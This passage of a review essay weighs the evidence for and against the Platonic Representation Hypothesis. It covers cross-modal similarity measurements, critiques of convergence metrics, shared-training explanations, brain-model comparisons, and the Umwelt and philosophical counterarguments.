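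The percentages also depend on the choice of ceiling. Vision models from the same family reach an RSA of about 0.95 with each other, but DINOv2 and DINOv3 reach only about 0.82. An image-text RSA of 0.55 is 58% of the first ceiling and 67% of the second, so there is a sizable gap with either one.

Real data also lack the one-to-one pairing of images and captions that the 2024 argument assumes. Koepke and colleagues tested how this affects the scores, using one dataset with 11 generated captions for each image and another with 12 generated images for each text prompt. Mutual kNN fell as they added more captions per image or more images per prompt, even when they counted any caption or image from the right group as a match.

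Much of this decline comes from the measure itself. When 12 images are made from the same prompt, each image's nearest neighbors will be the other 11, while the prompt's nearest neighbor has to be a different prompt. The two lists of neighbors then differ even if both models represent the material in the same way. The current version of the critique therefore attributes this result to a flaw in the evaluation protocol and doesn't treat it as evidence that the models' representations differ.

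### Broad categories and fine detail

The ImageNet results also suggest that image and text models agree more on the strongest directions of variation in their representations than on the weaker ones. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each representation, image-text RSA was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they added the weaker directions. Models of the same modality continue to agree when the weaker directions are included, so those directions are not just noise.

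The paper describes this as agreement on coarse layout and disagreement on fine structure, with the largest gap where the structure is finest. Some of its figures fit this description poorly. In what should be the finest test, which compared only images within the same ImageNet class, image-text RSA reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling. In the coarsest test, which replaced each class with its average, image-text RSA was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the weakest pair of vision models. The two results are similar, and the lowest percentages come from ranking all individual images together. The collapse in large galleries is better evidence for a lack of fine agreement.

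The agreement between images and text can be strong enough to be useful at the level of categories. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) computed, for each word, the direction in a language model's internal states that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. It did the same for each class in 19 image classifiers trained on ImageNet without any text.

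They then used nearly 600 class names to fit a single rotation from the language model's directions to a classifier's, and tested it on 120 held-out classes. Adding a held-out class's rotated direction to the classifier's internal state raised that class's score above almost all others. The method also worked from the classifier to the language model.

A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so the two sets of directions must have roughly the same shape. This is a stronger form of similarity than shared neighbors. But it applies to whole categories, and people chose and named the ImageNet classes before any classifier learned them. It is little evidence of whether the models would order a hundred photographs of elephants in the same way.

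### Video, sound and three-dimensional shapes

Video contains more information than a single image, so it offers another test of the cap. *Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared vision and language models on 1,024 short videos, each with ten captions by different people. With one frame and one caption, the best score was about 0.21. Using more frames and all ten captions raised it to close to 0.4 without retraining.

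They offer this as a partial answer to the question of whether 0.16 is a high or a low score, since much of the shortfall came from giving the models too little to work with. For n_f frames and n_c captions, they fitted the formula

score = S∞ − (C_f · n_f^(−α) + C_c · n_c^(−β))

where S∞ is the score with unlimited frames and captions, and the two subtracted terms are the penalties for having too few. For VideoMAEv2, a video model trained without text, S∞ is about 0.41. Going from one caption to ten cuts the caption penalty from 0.13 to less than 0.01, so further captions would add almost nothing. On this estimate, even unlimited data of this kind would leave the score far below 1. It would also remain below the figure of about 0.5 that Herbst and colleagues measured for models of the same modality on images and captions, though the datasets differ.

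Extra information does not fully explain the increase either. On a second video dataset, Zhu and colleagues used a language model to split one long caption into ten short ones. Together, the ten scored higher than the original, though they presumably added no information.

The agreement also depends little on the order of events. For artificial clips of colored shapes appearing one after another, the language models represented a caption most similarly to one that used the same words but put the shapes in the opposite order. For real videos, reordering the events in each caption lowered alignment only modestly. The drop was larger for the better-aligned models, which may mean that they are beginning to capture order.

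Koepke and colleagues repeated their gallery test on 100,000 videos and 100,000 sound recordings, each with captions. As with images, agreement fell when k stayed small and held steady when k was 1% of the gallery. Stronger language models aligned slightly better with video but no better with sound, possibly because the audio captions are very short.

Three-dimensional shapes align with text even more weakly. In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Hadgi, Moschella and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 3D shapes alone and used 30,000 matched examples to fit a map from each network to a text model. They tested each map by using it to match 500 new shapes to their descriptions, where guessing would get 0.2% right. The map from PointBERT, one of the 3D networks, to the text model RoBERTa got 7.8% right. This rose to 23.2% when they first reduced both representations to the 50 directions that correlated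 most strongly with each other. A 3D network trained together with images and text reached 55.2%.

These figures show that the 3D networks learn something that descriptions also capture, but finding it took thousands of matched examples. This is a much weaker form of agreement than two representations having the same shape to begin with. The 3D networks may just be weaker than image networks, though, because 3D datasets are small compared with image collections. The study doesn't test whether alignment grows as the 3D networks improve.

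### Using one modality to train another

The 2024 paper also predicted that sentences should help train a vision model even when they aren't matched to images. *Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, 2025), which Isola coauthored, tested this by feeding images and text in turn through one shared network, so that both adjusted the same weights. It then discarded the text side and tested the network on images.

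Without labels linking the two modalities, the gains in image classification were small but consistent, from 0.35 to 3.6 percentage points on eight datasets. The gains were mostly larger with labels. When a classifier had only one labeled image per class, adding text about the classes raised average accuracy on nine datasets from 45.5% to 51.4%. With full training, adding text raised the average from 81.5% to 84.0%, although accuracy fell slightly on one dataset. Images and text also improved the classification of sounds, but text on unrelated subjects did not help.

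The labeled version still links text to images by class, although no sentence is paired with a particular image. Each sentence and each image has a class label, and the classifier starts from the average text vector for each class. The smaller gains without labels are therefore the cleaner test of the prediction.

Huh and colleagues had also suggested that words and pixels should have an exchange rate. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, Gupta and colleagues estimated that one image was worth about 228 words with CLIP, and about 1,034 words with separately trained vision and language models. They did not test the other half of the prediction, that images improve performance on text. Their method also makes the two modalities share weights, so the results show that shared structure is useful, but not that separately trained models converge on it.

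### Isola and Efros

Researchers disagree about how much the remaining differences matter, partly because they disagree about what to study. "The endeavor of science is to find the universals," Isola told Quanta Magazine in January 2026, a few months before the critique by Koepke and colleagues appeared. He finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not, because he thinks commonalities explain more than differences do. Efros thinks the differences reveal more. He called the MIT researchers good friends but said he thinks they're wrong.

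Isola's preference is a good reason to look for common structure, but a weaker defense of the hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts that the differences will shrink, so differences that persist in better models count against it. The four MIT authors do not appear to have published a joint reply to the critique, but Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing the disagreements openly.

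## Whether shared reality or shared training explains the similarity

Some of the similarity between networks is real, so it needs a cause, and shared reality is only one candidate.

Huh and colleagues proposed three causes of the similarity. The first is the number of tasks a model must handle. Every training example and objective rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, and general-purpose models can differ less. The second is size. If a best representation exists, two small networks may be unable to express it and learn different substitutes, while two large ones can both learn it. The third is simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

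These causes could make networks trained on any large, demanding dataset converge, even if the data were invented. The link to reality depends on the further claim that models trained on more data get better at capturing the process that generated the data. That is plausible, but for internet data the process includes people deciding what to photograph and write about.

The rival explanation is that networks resemble each other because people train them in similar ways. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge copy of the public web. Most language models also learn by predicting the next word, and most recent vision and language models are transformers.

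Agreement between a vision model and a language model is harder to attribute to shared training, because the two usually share neither training examples nor objectives. But people produced both kinds of data. Someone chose to photograph a lighthouse, and someone wrote a caption mentioning what people usually notice about lighthouses. The language model has learned from many sentences that reflect similar judgments. Its agreement with the vision model could therefore come from lighthouses themselves or from how people tend to photograph and describe them.

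### Changing the data and the tasks

Li and colleagues trained pairs of small models and controlled how much the models in each pair had in common. In the data experiments, both models learned the same task from datasets of the same size, and the team varied the share of identical examples in each class from none to all. The models included image classifiers, a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and reconstruct images, and language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories. For each setting, the team trained ten pairs of image models or six pairs of text models.

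Similarity, measured by CKA, rose steadily with the share of training examples the models had in common, both on test data like the training data and on unfamiliar data. Some VAE results were exceptions, which the team attributes to that network's small capacity.

The effect of shared tasks is harder to isolate, because two classifiers with more classes in common usually have more training images in common too. Li and colleagues first increased both overlaps together. CKA again rose in most cases, but on familiar test images it fell for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two datasets with many classes. They attribute the drop to a wider spread of features in models that shared more classes. That explanation is doubtful, because CKA ignores overall scale. The familiar test images also appear to come only from classes that both models had learned. If so, pairs with little overlap were tested on fewer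 classes, and their scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

To separate tasks from data, the team built ColorShapeDigit800K, a dataset in which each image combines a shape, a digit and a color. Both models in a pair trained on exactly the same images, and only the labels changed:

- With no task overlap, one model learned to name the shape (8 classes) and the other the digit (10 classes).
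- With partial overlap, each model learned two attributes, one of which they had in common (80 or 100 classes).
- With full overlap, both learned shape, digit and color together (800 classes).

CKA rose with task overlap even though the images stayed the same. However, the labels also became more detailed at each step, so some of the rise may come from harder tasks rather than shared ones. Training two models on shape alone would have helped separate the two effects. If harder tasks explain part of the rise, that would support the first cause proposed by Huh and colleagues, since harder tasks also leave fewer solutions.

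The team then calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap with fixed images, and 0.747 when tasks and data overlapped together. These figures do not establish that tasks matter more than data, because mutual information measures how closely CKA tracks the overlap, not how much CKA rises. The task figure also comes from one type of network on one artificial dataset, while the data figure averages over classifiers, the VAE and language models.

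The study has other limits, most of which Li and colleagues acknowledge. The models were small, both models in a pair always had the same architecture, and the main results rely on CKA. Wide vectors can inflate CKA, but this is less of a concern here because the width stayed the same as the overlap changed. The models' small size matters more, since the 2024 hypothesis is about large models with many abilities.

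Shared reality could still contribute to the similarity even though overlap in training data also has an effect. The pairs of models with no training images in common still learned from pictures of the same kinds of things, so their remaining similarity could come from those things, the shared task or the shared architecture. These experiments also did not test the 2024 hypothesis's prediction that two models trained on different but very large sets of tasks will develop similar representations.

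### Similarity to brains

Human brains share no architecture or training set with neural networks, so engineering habits are a less obvious explanation when the two are similar. Huh and colleagues cite this similarity as evidence for the hypothesis and suggest that it may arise because brains and networks face similar tasks and data.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, tested what makes vision models resemble the brain. They trained versions of the vision model DINOv3 from scratch, varying the model's size, the amount of training and the type of image. They then fitted a linear map from each model's activations to recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at photographs, and correlated the map's predictions with the brain activity recorded for other photographs. The recordings were brain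 scans of eight people and magnetic measurements of four others.

Training, model size and image type all affected how similar the models were to brains. For the largest model, the average correlation with the brain scans rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it. Larger models had consistently but only slightly higher correlations, from 0.096 for a model with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. The team also trained three otherwise identical models on 10 million images each, using everyday photographs for one, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third. All three became more similar to brains with training, but the one trained on everyday photographs scored highest.

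The satellite and cell image results suggest that some similarity doesn't depend on shared subject matter. A street and a cell under a microscope have little in common beyond basic visual patterns, and Raugel and colleagues conclude that these patterns are enough for partial convergence with early visual areas. But the advantage of everyday photographs shows that the choice of data still matters. All the models had the same basic design and objective. The scores also compare each model with brains and don't measure how similar the three models are to one another.

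*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies comparing language models with brain scans and concluded that they support the Platonic hypothesis. The reasoning is that if better models approach a representation of reality, and brains have one too, then better models should match brains more closely. Several of the studies found this, but others did not. Lin and colleagues found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed once they controlled for the length of the models' vectors. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words matched brains nearly as well as models trained on billions.

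Even a clean trend would not settle the question, because language models learn from sentences that people produced. They could therefore come to resemble human brains whether or not either represents reality accurately.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, suggest another reason why very different models might match brains about equally well. They describe a network that learned to classify both an easy and a hard feature of its inputs correctly. The easy feature accounted for more than half of the variation in the network's representation, and the hard one for only about 5%. Similarity scores such as RSA therefore mostly reflect easy features. In some of the experiments, networks trained only on hard tasks looked more similar to networks trained on easier tasks than to each other.

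If simple features dominate the similarity scores between models and brains, they may also dominate the scores between models. Networks learn these features under almost any training objective, so two networks could score well without having much else in common. That would fit the coarse agreement between image and text models.

### Colors in pixels and colors in words

The best evidence against a pure shared-training explanation may be a small case study in the 2024 paper. Huh and colleagues took random pairs of pixels within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and calculated the pointwise mutual information of each pair of colors. They then arranged the colors in three dimensions, placing colors that often occur together near each other.

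The language experiment put each of 20 color words into three short sentences, such as "This color is [word]", and measured the distances between the resulting vectors in two language models. The color arrangements from pixels and from words looked roughly alike, and both resembled CIELAB, a color space designed to match the differences people perceive.

The image side of this result comes from counting pixels and involves no neural network, so an architecture or training objective shared with the language model can't explain the match. A physical regularity probably explains it. Nearby pixels often belong to the same surface, where color changes gradually, so similar colors tend to occur together.

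The evidence is thin, though. It rests on only twenty points, and the researchers rotated, shifted, scaled and, where needed, mirrored each arrangement to fit CIELAB as well as possible before comparing them. Both language models were versions of RoBERTa, so they hardly count as independent confirmations. Cameras also record color in three channels suited to human eyes, so the study supports a common structure in the world as people see it but does not show how much of that structure depends on human vision.

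### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) build a rival theory on this dependence on the observer. "Umwelt" is a biological term for the world as a particular kind of organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red, because its senses suit its needs. In their view, a system's representations depend on constraints such as its environment, senses, goals and energy supply. For a neural network, the constraints are its architecture, data and objective.

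On this theory, two systems form similar representations to the extent that their constraints overlap. Current networks resemble each other and human brains because they learn from pictures people took, often sort them into categories people named, and have designs partly inspired by human vision. The similarity found in studies that compare only such systems may therefore reflect one human-centered cluster rather than a universal endpoint.

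The two theories make different predictions, although the 2024 paper's caveats bring them closer together.

| | 2024 hypothesis | Umwelt Representation Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Why models agree | They approximate the same reality | Their constraints overlap |
| Differences between capable, general models | Shrink with scale if the inputs carry enough information | Remain, and follow differences in constraints |
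| Models with nonhuman data or senses | Approach the same representation, as far as the shared information allows | Tend to form clusters of their own |

Bosch and colleagues argue that the known differences between systems are systematic, but would be random errors if the systems were converging on a universal endpoint. For example, mantis shrimp have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while humans have three. Many vision networks also recognize objects mainly by texture, while people rely more on shape.

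The animal examples are weak evidence against the 2024 hypothesis, which predicts full convergence only among systems that have enough information and must do well at many tasks. A shrimp and a human differ in both respects. The texture example is more relevant because networks and people can be shown the same photographs, but it would count against the hypothesis only if the difference persisted as networks became more capable.

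One weakness of the Umwelt theory is that it can accommodate almost any result. Unless researchers specify in advance which constraints matter and how much, they can attribute agreement to overlapping constraints and disagreement to different ones. Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal, such as those of solid obstacles, which an animal can detect by sight, touch or echo.

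They propose training models on much more varied data, senses, objectives and architectures and checking whether separate clusters appear. Raugel and colleagues' satellite and cell models are a small step in this direction, but their partial similarity to brains fits both theories. A better test would be to make such models much larger and see whether the gap closes. Bosch and colleagues doubt that unlimited scale would remove the differences between species. Whether it would is the main question for the 2024 hypothesis, but they consider it unhelpful for explaining the differences we observe.

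### What "reality" can mean here

Several philosophers and researchers accept that networks share some structure but deny that this structure is a model of reality. *Reality and Practice* (2026) argues that the reference to Plato does not follow from the 2024 paper's mathematics, because neither the kernels that the paper compares nor the PMI table where its derivation ends requires an ideal object behind the data.

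The paper's alternative draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. In this view, categories are useful groupings that people maintain through shared practices, and the common geometry of today's models reflects those practices as they are now. If so, the geometry should change as people change how they talk and what they photograph.

Huh and colleagues had already conceded much of the mathematical point by allowing "events" to be mere indices of observations. They add in a footnote that this may be closer to what Plato meant, since some scholars read the cave allegory as rejecting any true state of the world. On this reading, the joint distribution of the indices is the Platonic reality. This answers the objection, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that models recover ever better representations of the "actual world outside the cave."

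*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) starts from a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in bad light, we can't tell from correlation alone whether it represents dogs, a category that includes both dogs and horses in bad light, or the pattern of light reaching the eye. Similarity scores are also based on correlation, so they can show that two networks organize their inputs alike, but not what either network's internal states represent.

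Landau and Keren suggest looking at function, meaning how later parts of the system use a state and how that state contributes to success or failure at a task. They also grant that the 2024 hypothesis can be read more modestly, as a claim about shared statistical structure, and their argument doesn't challenge that reading. They are less convincing when they cite Gröger and colleagues as a sign that the reported alignment may be partly spurious, because the neighbor agreement that the 2024 paper relied on barely changed after calibration.

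In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Akhil Ramidi and Kevin Scharp defend the claim that a shared structure exists but reject the claim that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They take no position on whether the shared structure is growing, whether it is accurate, or whether its accuracy is increasing.

One argument against the shared-reality explanation is that representations can share structure even when the thing they represent doesn't exist. In English, the word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster", and its Portuguese counterpart has similar neighbors. Pictures of dragons follow the same pattern, though dragons don't exist. Another argument is that some descriptions depend on the observer. The same lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled. Color, the subject of the 2024 case study, is a standard philosophical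 example of a quality that depends on the observer.

These arguments work against a claim about fundamental reality, but the 2024 paper's formal claim is only about a statistical model of whatever generates the observations. Stories and pictures of dragons are observations too, and the footnote's notion of an event is broad enough to include them. Ramidi and Scharp therefore go too far when they say the framework cannot even model this case.

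Their objection about the source of the data is harder to answer. Ordinary photographs record the wavelengths that human eyes detect, usually from about eye level, and compression discards details that people rarely notice. Audio formats suit human hearing. All this data also comes from one planet, with its particular gravity, light and living things. Any structure the models share may therefore reflect human life on Earth, and an intelligence that evolved elsewhere might not share it.

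The footnote strengthens this objection. If reality is just the joint distribution of observations, it depends on who observes and what they choose to record. Everyday photographs and satellite images have different distributions, so two models, one trained on each, could match their own distributions perfectly and still disagree. Huh and colleagues can claim a single endpoint for all models only if events exist independently of any particular set of observations. The footnote makes this stronger reading of reality optional.

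Ramidi and Scharp's explanation combines shared reality with shared training. On their account, things occur together in the world, people experience those patterns, and the patterns then appear in the texts and images people make. The world thus contributes to the similarity between models through human experience. To find out how much that experience contributes, they suggest building simulated worlds with a known underlying structure, generating images, sounds and text from them, and testing whether separately trained models recover that structure.
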